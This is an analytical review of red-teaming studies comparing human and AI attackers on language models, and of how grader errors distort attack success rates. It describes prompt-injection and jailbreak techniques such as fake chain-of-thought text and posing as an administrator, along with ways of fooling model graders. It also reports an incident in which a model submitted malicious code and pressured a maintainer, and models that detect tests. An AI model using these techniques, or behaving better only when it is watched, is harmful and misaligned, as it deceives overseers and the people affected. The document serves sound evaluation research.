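In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests in an ordinary chat window, and each person had at most 30 minutes per request. On the three defences tested against both people and automated attacks, the human success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

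This result is now mainly of historical interest. The automated attacks consisted of a single message, whereas people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes took more than one turn. The study thus compared conversations with single messages as much as people with machines, and current attackers can hold conversations too. One of its findings has aged better. A defence called CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than its rival RR, but the red-teamers broke CYGNET more often. A developer choosing between the two on automated results would have picked the one that people found easier to break. (The automated figures for CYGNET came from its makers, so the reversal is suggestive rather than proven.)

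*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the second study, makes a fairer comparison. It tested defences against prompt injection with an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its attacks, and with a competition that drew over 500 people. The winner received $8,000, and whoever found the shortest working attack on a challenge received $200. Both sides attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The human participants collectively succeeded on all 29, while the automated search succeeded on 69%, with up to 800 queries for each.

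That comparison is between hundreds of people and a single run of one program. Nasr and colleagues expected several independent runs to do much better, since results varied a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The participants also had less information than a developer's own experts would, since they did not know which defences they were facing.

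| Study | What the human figure counts | People | Automated attacker | Main imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Probably the average human attack | 13% | 84% | GPT-Red could test drafts on one known target |
| Mulla and colleagues | One user on one challenge | 47.6% | 69.5% | About 60 times as many attempts per automated session |
| Li and colleagues | Up to three people per request | 20 to 65 points higher | Six attacks combined | Conversations against single messages |
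| Nasr and colleagues, group | Anyone in the competition | 100% | 69% | Hundreds of people against one run |
| Nasr and colleagues, individual | Best of three people | 75% | 69% | People put uneven effort into each task |

### Average attackers and the best attackers

Whether human or AI attackers do better can depend on how human success is counted. In one challenge of the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, only 0.2% of human submissions against a version of GPT-5 Mini succeeded. But the group counts as having broken the model if even one submission succeeds, and by that measure people scored 100%.

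For a safety test, the group figure is more relevant, because a publicly released model faces everyone at once and whoever finds a working attack can post it online. An average over the arena's 464 participants would largely hide how much can depend on a few of them. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked across many scenarios with only small changes of wording, and found five families of them. Four of the five each came from a single person. One person devised the largest family, which involved telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

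The strongest attacks also transferred best to other models. The 44 benchmark attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the arena, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who only counts successful attacks gives both kinds the same weight.

These findings are a reason to judge human experts by what the best of them find, and to judge machines the same way, by pooling several attacker models and many runs. None of the four studies compared a pool of strong AI attackers with a pool of strong people under equal budgets. A developer would need that comparison before dropping either human or AI red-teaming.

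### Whether the two find the same failures

Suppose the arena figures really were shares of scenarios. GPT-Red would then have broken 84% of scenarios and people 13%. These add up to less than 100%, so GPT-Red could have missed every scenario that people broke. That is very unlikely, because some scenarios are easier for everybody, but a higher success rate does not rule it out. A developer who wants to replace experts needs to know what share of the experts' discoveries the machine also makes.

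In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human and AI attackers both tried the same 29 combinations. People broke all 29 and the AI broke 20, so the AI found nothing that people had missed. The AI was a 2025 model that had not been trained for red-teaming, and GPT-Red would presumably have missed fewer.

Two attackers can break the same scenario through different weaknesses, so overlap in the scenarios they break doesn't fully show whether they find the same problems. In the email test, an attacker model might get the tax documents by faking a system message, while a person gets them with a chatty note from an invented accountant. If the developer fixes only the weakness the model found, the one the person found stays open.

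There is fairly good evidence that GPT-Red finds the kinds of attack that human red-teamers find. One of its strongest discoveries was the "fake chain of thought", planted text that imitates the target's private reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's instruction as its own idea. People in the arena used the same trick in nearly 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Wallace and colleagues ran the arena's human attacks against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The only apparent success was a grading error. GPT-Red's attacks had apparently covered the weaknesses that people exploited in the arena.

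But these were stored attacks written for older models, and replaying them understates what people can do when they adapt to the target. In one set of tests by Nasr and colleagues, a stored attack failed in every scenario, while human competitors succeeded in all of them.

An AI attacker can succeed more often than another while trying fewer routes. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), language models repeatedly attacked the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in on 85% of its runs, but it attacked the web service first and never reused a stolen password on another service, so it could miss routes that combine the two. GPT-4o-mini fully broke in on only 56% of runs but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A company trying to find all its weak points might learn more from GPT-4o-mini, despite its lower success rate. The target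 was ordinary software and both attackers are small by current standards, so the study is more an illustration than a measurement of AI red-teaming.

Training can also narrow the search, as it did in Tava's experiments, where attacks became less varied. An attack there was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded, and new attacks closely resembled earlier successes 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as chance would predict.

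If people and machines test the same model separately, their overlap gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in this way from two catches. If people find H failures, the machine finds M, and B of these are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ H × M / B.

If human testers find 20 failures, the machine finds 50, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 60, so about 40 remain. The formula works only if finding a failure by one method makes it no more likely that the other will find it. In practice, both will tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Someone also has to decide when two attacks exploit the same failure. Still, a developer with both lists could do this calculation in an afternoon, though it has to keep using human testers to get one of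 them.

Some researchers use both human and AI attackers. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that shows the model outside text as an image, and it combines the attacks that people and machines find into one result. Seven paid experts worked for a total of 144 hours and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model, as text or as an image. The experts' part of the study did not cover three pairs of tasks, so the result for those depends on the automated attackers alone. Machines can fill such gaps cheaply, while experts contribute attacks that a program may not try.

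### Long conversations, images and specialist knowledge

GPT-Red's 84% comes from one kind of attack. In the arena, the attacker planted one piece of content and the agent had one turn to respond, so attackers could not use long conversations, which human attackers had done well in the study by Li and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn conversations, images and jailbreaks. It can produce convincing image attacks, such as a coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it, but OpenAI did not compare these with human ones.

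Biology matters more for systemic risk, but the direct evidence on it is old. Li and colleagues also used a model whose developers had tried to make it forget hazardous biology, and asked attackers to recover the answers to 43 questions. The human attackers spent 240 hours in total, and their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, even though they had no technical background in biosecurity. They did worse than on the general requests, and the researchers suspected that specialist knowledge would have helped.

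So neither side in that contest had real expertise. Today's best models know far more biology than the attackers of 2024 and might well beat the same people. That may not be true of a trained virologist, who may notice that answering a harmless-looking question about storing samples would supply the one step an attacker lacks. Noticing this takes judgement about the subject rather than about prompts. The trial of ARES with biologists does not settle this, because it did not measure which failures each method missed.

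### Targets that recognise a test

A test can also miss a failure because the target detects the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. The UK AI Security Institute encountered this problem in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a cybersecurity test in July, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the newer models are safer or just better at detecting tests.

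Automated testing may be more exposed to this problem. A program that builds thousands of scenarios from a few templates is likely to leave the same traces in all of them, such as a mailbox with only six emails or a company that exists nowhere else. A person who attacks the finished product through the normal app leaves fewer traces. But the number of traces depends more on the setting than on who writes the attack, and the people in the arena also worked in simulated settings.

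An unrealistic test can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is. In the arena, attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time and attacks on agents using other tools 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to break because they came from real transcripts and so resembled the models' safety training more closely. A developer could check for such effects by repeating some attacks in the real product. OpenAI did this with the AI-run vending machine. GPT-Red first practiced its attacks in a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals on the live system by posing as a trusted administrator.

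### Choosing what to test

In the vending machine test, OpenAI's staff chose the three goals and GPT-Red found out how to reach them. In the comparisons between people and machines, the organisers likewise fixed the harmful action, the forbidden request or the secret in advance, and the attackers looked for a way to get it. None of these studies measured whether people or machines are better at noticing a kind of failure that nobody had specified in advance. This limitation applies equally to the studies that people won and those that machines won.

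Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Chouldechova and colleagues call manual testing critical for finding new kinds of attack, but they say so in passing and did not measure it. Developers still pay for human attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the prompt injection arena ran again several times in 2026, most recently in August. Reflection, the company behind Beam, and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on AI agents in commercial use. This spending is only weak evidence that people find attacks machines miss, because developers also get publicity and new training data from such contests.

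In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something close to the stronger claim that only people have the judgement to decide what is worth testing. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, including one about making models resist adversarial prompts. Each participant proposed experiments, a separate AI system carried them out, and the participant used the results to decide what to try next. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

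Much of red-teaming is work of this kind once someone has set the goal, and it is no longer plausible that machines are bad at it. But Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as including the choice of problem, and they deliberately left that part unmeasured by giving every participant the problem. They also picked tasks with quick feedback and a clear score, which a search for unknown dangers does not have. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, which matters to anyone planning to use a general model as a tester.

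*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice of problem, and AI did worse there. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching what people chose to work on, and using up to 17 times as many agents did not close the gap. Surprisingly, the agents had less trouble finding the right general direction than turning it into a concrete approach. The comparison favours people, since it gives no credit for good ideas that nobody published. But if the pattern holds for red-teaming, a company can't supply a missing point of view by running more copies of the same attacker. It would do better to have specialists and a model each list possible failures before seeing the other's list, and then test everything on both lists.

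## How grading errors change a test result

An attack success rate depends on the grader as well as the attacker. In the weekend test, the grader flagged 40 of 200,000 answers. The official can't tell from this number how many of the 40 were harmful, or how many harmful answers the grader missed. Both kinds of error can distort the result badly when real failures are rare.

### Precision, recall and specificity

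Take an invented test of 10,000 attempts, of which 100 (1%) truly succeed. "Truly" here means that qualified people who read the answer carefully would call it a failure. Grader A sorts the answers like this:

| | Real failures | Harmless outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,801 | 9,806 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, which medical statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the grader flags, here 95 of 100, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the grader leaves unflagged, here 9,801 of 9,900, or 0.99. Precision is the share of flags that are real failures, here 95 of 194, or 0.49. About half of Grader A's flags are wrong despite its high specificity, because there are 99 times as many harmless outputs as harmful ones. Grader A therefore reports a success rate of 1.94%, nearly double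 the true rate.

Grader B, with a recall of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.999, catches 30 of the 100 real failures and wrongly flags about 10 harmless outputs, so it reports a rate of 0.40% on the same answers. A developer could cut its published rate by almost four fifths just by switching from A to B. Real graders can differ even more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found recall between 0.06 and 0.97 among four graders.

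Precision also depends on how often attempts succeed. If half of the 10,000 attempts had succeeded, Grader A's precision would have been 0.99, with the same recall and specificity. A developer who measures precision on known jailbreaks will therefore greatly overestimate it for a release test in which very few attempts succeed.

### Correcting the reported rate

If a tester knows a grader's recall and specificity, she can work back from the reported rate to the true one. Call the true rate θ, the reported rate p, the recall r and the specificity s. Real failures add rθ to the reported rate, and false alarms add (1 − s)(1 − θ), so

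p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ) = (1 − s) + (r + s − 1)θ.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

For Grader A this is (0.0194 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0094 / 0.94 = 1%. For Grader B, using the unrounded rate of 0.399%, it is 0.00299 / 0.299, which is also 1%. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

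The first equation implies that false alarms and missed failures cancel out when the true failure rate is (1 − s) / (2 − r − s). The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that value and too low when it is above. The value is about 17% for Grader A and only 0.14% for Grader B, so Grader B makes almost any model with a measurable problem look better than it is.

A company that sets its own limit has to convert that limit too. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by substituting the limit for θ in the first equation. Suppose the company will release a model only if fewer than 0.5% of attacks succeed. The converted limit for Grader B is 0.25%, so the model fails with Grader B's result of 0.40%, even though 0.40% is below the original limit.

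Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. This removes the false alarms but, as Gao acknowledges, doesn't account for missed failures. It would turn Grader B's 0.40% into 0.30%, which is further from the true rate.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates in the test as in the validation sample. Suppose the company measured Grader A's specificity as 0.99 on last year's model. The new model refuses more plainly, so the grader's specificity is now 0.999 and it reports a rate of 1.05%. The company still subtracts false alarms at the old rate, so the grader's improvement leads it to estimate a true rate of 0.05%, which is 20 times lower than the real rate of 1%.

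Chouldechova and colleagues show that a grader's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In their constructed example, two models each fail on half of all attempts, and the grader judges 80% of each model's outputs correctly. The measured failure rates are still 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the grader makes a different mix of errors on each. They also cite evidence that errors vary with the attack. For example, attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may draw confused answers, which some graders mistake for successful attacks.

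Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the correction made the estimate less accurate. Two language models answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. By one grader's raw verdicts, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a tie. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with r + s − 1 at about 0.09, and much better on Qwen's. Because the formula divides by r + s − 1, a small mismatch in error rates causes a large error when the grader is weak.

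Small validation samples can also produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated a grader's specificity from three labelled examples in one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero, which is reasonable, but a reader could easily mistake that zero for a finding that no failures occurred.

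Measuring rare failures accurately takes large samples. Suppose experts label 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful outputs to measure Grader A's errors. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues, the 95% interval for the true rate of 1% still runs from roughly 0.3% to 1.7%, mostly because of uncertainty about specificity. Recall is hard to estimate from a random sample because 1,000 outputs from this test would contain only about ten real failures. If a grader catches three of the ten, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

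The tester can add harmful examples from elsewhere to the validation sample. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when failures are more common in the validation sample than in the test, as long as recall and specificity stay the same. But these examples may be easier to recognise than the ones a new attacker produces, in which case the measured recall will be too high.

Fiedler had more success with another estimator, which starts from human labels on the tested model's own outputs and relies less on worse graders. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about three times the true margin. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) puts limits on how bad the grader can be, which steadies the estimate when labels are scarce but adds a small bias. All of these methods need some human labels.

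The correction as given here also applies only to rates per attempt. In a rate per scenario, one flagged attempt is enough to count the scenario as broken, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts. If the target never fails and the grader's specificity is 0.99, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that for some attacks that draw many answers from the target, a single flagged success is weak evidence of a real one. A person should read the flagged answer before the scenario is counted as broken.

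### What zero flagged failures shows

A test that produces no flags does not show that the risk is zero. In the 1990s, some surgeons reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that after n operations without a given complication, its risk could still be as high as about 3/n.

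The number 3 comes from the usual 95% confidence level. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, the chance of no success in n independent attempts is (1 − θ)^n. That chance falls to 5% when θ is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 attempts without a success, the upper bound on θ is therefore about 0.1%.

That holds if the grader catches every success. With a recall of r, an attempt produces a correct flag with probability rθ, so the bound rises to about

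3 / (n·r).

With Grader B's recall of 0.30, the bound is 0.33% instead of 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.33%, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. If the tester knows only that the recall is above 0.07, the bound is 1.4%.

Veterinary authorities use the same reasoning to show that a region is free of a cattle disease, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. They choose the infection rate they want to be able to detect, then work out how many animals to test. In the same way, an AI developer using Grader B would need 10,000 independent attempts without a flag to rule out a success rate of 0.1%.

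Attempts in the same scenario tend to have related results, much as animals on the same farm tend to infect each other. Testing 100 animals on one farm therefore reveals less than testing one animal on each of 100 farms. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test items from performance on all items of that kind. If the weekend test had 2,000 scenarios, and the official wants to know about scenarios the company did not write, the relevant n is closer to 2,000 than to 200,000. Even then, the company's scenarios have to be representative of the rest.

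### Why an adaptive search breaks the bound

An adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, because they build on one another. Suppose it makes 3,000 attempts by wording each of 30 ideas in 100 slightly different ways, and all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The tester then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% of ideas instead of 0.1% of attempts.

The success rate changes as the attacker learns, so there is also no single rate to bound. A later attacker may search differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) similarly argues that a certificate against an attacker with a fixed success rate does not cover one who changes tactics after seeing that the system has passed.

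Grading errors also affect the search for attacks. If the grader misses a success, the attacker abandons a working attack and tries something else. It may then never produce the clearer successes that the grader would have caught. Recall measured on a fixed set of outputs does not include this loss.

Even so, failure by a strong adaptive attacker is often better evidence of safety than failure by a weak one with ten times the attempts, but the formula does not account for the attacker's strength. The tester can still use the formula by counting whole searches instead of individual attempts. Suppose the tester restarts the attacker from scratch 60 times with different random choices, and the grader detects no success. The chance that another such search would succeed is then at most about 5% if the grader detects every successful search, or about 17% if it detects only 30% of them. These figures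 apply only to that attacker on those scenarios.

### Why high agreement can hide missed failures

Developers often describe a grader by how often its labels match people's. In the invented test, Grader B's labels match people's more often than Grader A's do, but Grader B misses 14 times as many failures. The last row of the table shows a grader that labels everything harmless.

| | Failures missed, of 100 | Reported rate | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
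|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 5 | 1.94% | 98.96% | 0.64 |
| Grader B | 70 | 0.40% | 99.20% | 0.43 |
| Never flags anything | 100 | 0% | 99.00% | 0 |

The agreement figure depends mostly on the 9,900 harmless outputs. Grader B gains more agreement by avoiding 89 false alarms than it loses by missing 65 additional failures. Reynolds (2026) found a similar result in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, a small pilot in which a language model graded 54 outputs. The grader agreed with Reynolds's labels 67% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of label, but it agreed on none of the outputs he had labelled as a safety risk.

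Cohen's kappa, in the last column, adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. It identifies the useless grader, but it also changes with the share of attempts that succeed. Grader A's kappa is 0.64 in the table, but the same grader would score 0.94 if half the attempts succeeded. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes the paradox that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa because one label dominates.

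In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, because it does not depend on how common failures are. In one of their examples, from Meta, 83 of 1,000 outputs were violations. Plain accuracy was higher for a grader that missed 36 of the violations than for one that missed 20, and balanced accuracy reversed the ranking. They want a single number because recall and specificity can rank graders differently, and their choice is sensible for comparing models. A safety test needs more detail, because a balanced accuracy of 0.90 could belong to a grader that misses no failures or to one that misses a fifth of them. The developer should therefore report recall and specificity separately, with the number of labelled examples behind each.

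### Which errors people notice

False alarms make a model look worse than it is, while missed failures make it look safer than it is. False alarms also tend to get corrected. Meletis and colleagues note that veterinary programmes can usually treat specificity as perfect, because vets follow up every positive test until they confirm or refute it. AI developers have the same incentive to check reported failures, since a false alarm could delay a release. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked a grader against human labels and found 35 false alarms and only 4 missed failures, so it treats its reported violation rates as upper bounds.

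Nobody automatically follows up an answer that the grader passed. A developer that reads only the flagged answers can measure the grader's precision but not its recall. Under a duty to find and reduce serious risks, missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms, because they remain in the released model and appear as passes in the test report. False alarms cause problems too, such as wasted expert time, but the developer can see them.

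Checking for missed failures takes a lot of reading. In the weekend test, the grader passed 199,960 answers. If experts read a random 1,000 of these and find nothing harmful, up to 0.3% of the passed answers, or about 600, could still be failures. That is 15 times the number of flags. To bring the bound down to 40, they would have to read about 15,000 answers. They would probably find failures sooner by starting with the answers the grader came closest to flagging, but the 3/n rule would not apply because that sample would not be random.

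## How accurate model graders are

Grader A and Grader B are invented examples. When researchers checked real graders against human labels, agreement ranged from little better than chance to 96%. Much of that range comes from which outputs the researchers chose, so the same grader can look excellent in one audit and useless in another.

### One classifier in two audits

HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests, and its makers trained a classifier to recognise answers that comply with those requests. Gao found that this classifier judged 90% of answers correctly. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it judged only 45% correctly in one condition and 58% in another.

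Gao used 596 answers that HarmBench's makers had collected to validate the classifier, which gave it some advantage. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority view as correct. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Gao also asked three small general models a yes-or-no question about each answer. Their precision was between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall was 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06. The model with the lowest recall caught 16 of about 270 harmful answers. Gao did not tune the question, so its wording may explain some of the misses. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the graders that a frontier developer could use.

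*A Coin Flip for Safety* used 100 HarmBench requests, four open target models and five attacks. One attack simply repeated the plain request, and another had a language model rewrite it. Two searched for strings of characters that would make the target comply, one of them guided by a grader's score. The fifth, Best-of-N, sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. A preliminary grader went through the results, and people labelled 6,642 of the outputs it had flagged. They considered only 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. (The March 2026 preprint attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts are clear.)

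The researchers then tested four dedicated classifiers on 2,746 of the labelled outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The paper gives the classifiers' average accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to plain requests and 58% accurate on a larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for flagging an output did not help much. On the Llama model's outputs, a classifier called JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

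The preliminary grader explains much of the gap between the two audits. It had already removed the plain refusals, which any grader gets right, and kept only the outputs it had flagged as harmful. In the weekend test, where nearly all answers are probably refusals, the HarmBench classifier would be right far more often than 57% of the time. But the official cares most about the few answers that look harmful, and the 57% figure describes the classifier's accuracy on those fairly well.

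People labelled only flagged outputs, so the audit barely measures missed failures. The labels recorded whether the target was at least partly willing to comply, not whether its answer was correct, so malicious code that would never run still counted as harmful. All four graders were older classifiers. The researchers left out proprietary models, partly because sending them harmful material often led to account suspensions. The audit therefore cannot establish how well a 2026 frontier model grades.

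In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision for that attack. Best-of-N had produced so many outputs that the grader wrongly marked many as harmful. Human reviewers also didn't find the outputs more harmful as the attacks continued to optimise, although the preliminary filter may have hidden some of the early improvement.

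The researchers also found that average accuracy rose to 70% when they kept only the 41 requests that the graders judged most accurately. This smaller set is a cleaner benchmark, but a company that used only those 41 requests would not test for the harms that are hardest to judge.

### The same outputs under different graders

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compares different graders on the same answers. The researchers used Garak, an open-source program that sends stock attacks to a model and counts the successes. Most of its built-in graders are simple rules, such as a search for refusal phrases. The researchers then had Grok 4.1 regrade the answers, about 23,000 from three target models. Grok and the built-in graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of the answers in six of those categories.

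To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a referee. In the 22 disputed categories, Grok matched the referee on 89% of answers and the built-in graders on 72%. The gap was widest in the "Misleading" category (94% against 2%) and was also wide for requests to write malware (95% against 21%). The simple rules did better in four categories. These figures measure agreement with another AI model, so if Grok and GPT-5.2 misgrade an answer in the same way, Grok's grade counts as correct. GPT-5.2 matched the first author's labels on 93% of 200 outputs. The study is good evidence against keyword rules but weaker evidence for any particular model grader.

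In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) compared model graders, including a recent frontier model, with one another. She disguised 100 harmful requests in nine ways and sent them to two small target models, which gave 900 answers each. Eight graders sorted the answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The table shows the share of answers each grader labelled as compliance, which is the attack success rate per attempt.

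| Grader | Answers from Qwen 2.5 7B | Answers from Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| People (estimate from a sample) | 27.1% | 28.2% |

The three smallest graders labeled most of the harmful answers as "evasion". The rubric described evasion partly by style, such as retreating into fiction or a general overview, and many of the attacks asked for those styles. A grader that relies on style would therefore label a story containing working instructions as evasion. Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of the attacks on the Gemma model as successful, yet its labels matched Gemini's on 78% of answers because most answers were refusals.

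Without those three graders, the highest rate in each of four such sets of answers was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest. That gap is much smaller, but a developer could still halve its reported success rate by switching graders from gpt-oss-20b to Llama 3.3 70B.

The human estimate is higher than every grader's, which suggests that even the best graders missed some harm. But the estimate is rough, because weighting reduced the effective sample sizes to 59 and 33 answers, giving 95% intervals of about 16% to 38% and about 13% to 44%. Those intervals include the estimates from Claude Opus 5 and both gpt-oss models. The annotators also chose from six labels instead of four.

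Bin Safi found that decisions about the rubric can matter as much as the choice of grader. For example, a model asked how to steal card data might explain how to protect it instead. Counting such answers as evasions rather than refusals raised Claude Opus 5's share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. This and two other changes made after the first grading raised the share from 42% to 59%, while the share of compliance barely changed. A paper that counts every non-refusal as a success would therefore report a much higher success rate than one that counts only compliance.

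She also suggests publishing how often each grader used each label, a check that needs no human labels. If one grader almost never uses "compliance" and several competent ones often do, someone should read what it labelled "evasion".

### Fooling a grader

Gao tried to fool graders by adding harmless text around answers that each grader had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. When the grader was a general model, at least one of the additions reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the answers, depending on the model. For the HarmBench classifier, the figure was only 3.4%, but a search with access to the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people read 80 of the answers with reversed verdicts and confirmed that all were still harmful. In two cases, one of them was at first misled by an opening that sounded like a refusal.

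Chatbots often open with an apology or a warning and then answer anyway, so text that sways graders can appear in a real test without anyone adding it on purpose. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. It also cites RobustJudge, a study in which some attacks made graders pass every harmful output.

Graders can also score failures as successes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested models that grade whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted replies consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. Two large open models accepted a stock opening phrase with nothing after it in 60% to 90% of cases. The researchers also trained graders that resisted these tricks, so the weakness is not inherent in model grading.

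*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers some evidence that attackers learn to exploit graders. JailJudge did worst on outputs from the attack that used a grader's score to guide its search. A developer can reduce this risk by scoring the final attacks with a different grader from the one that guided the search.

The target may also take the grading into account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", where the model's written reasoning refers to how its answer will be graded or rewarded. This adds to the problem of targets that recognise a test, though it does not by itself show that the model misleads graders.

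### Telling a workable answer from a plausible one

For the most serious risks, a grader has to judge whether an answer would work. A laboratory protocol might have the right headings and sensible quantities but include one step that would kill the culture. A grader that accepts it as workable raises a false alarm, while one that rejects a working protocol because its method is unusual misses a real danger. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites several studies of false alarms, which found that many supposed jailbreaks gave made-up or useless instructions. Researchers have measured missed dangers much less.

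The most direct evidence comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about laboratory techniques and reported in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that an automated grader scored the answers as well as human experts did. They called this finding preliminary and asked for a more rigorous study.

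Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested graders on 48 of these questions and answers. Each question had its own rubric with up to 22 items, and three biologists with doctorates had scored the answers. GPT-4.1, with the rubric in its prompt, differed from the biologists' mean score by an average of 12% of the scale. Three research assistants with at most introductory biology differed by 19%, though the gap between them and GPT-4.1 was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. Claude 3.5 Haiku differed by 26%, even with the rubric.

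The more elaborate methods that Dev and colleagues tried mostly did no better than giving the model the experts' rubric. Having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail raised GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench answers from 10% to 44%.

These results are weaker evidence about grading dangerous answers than they seem. The small model Mistral-7B wrote the 48 answers, and its mistakes were probably easy to spot. A frontier model's answer may mention everything on the rubric and still fail at a single step. The average error also combines scores that are too high and too low, so it does not show how often the grader missed a workable answer. On the other hand, the graders were models from 2024 and 2025, and current models have much more knowledge of biology.

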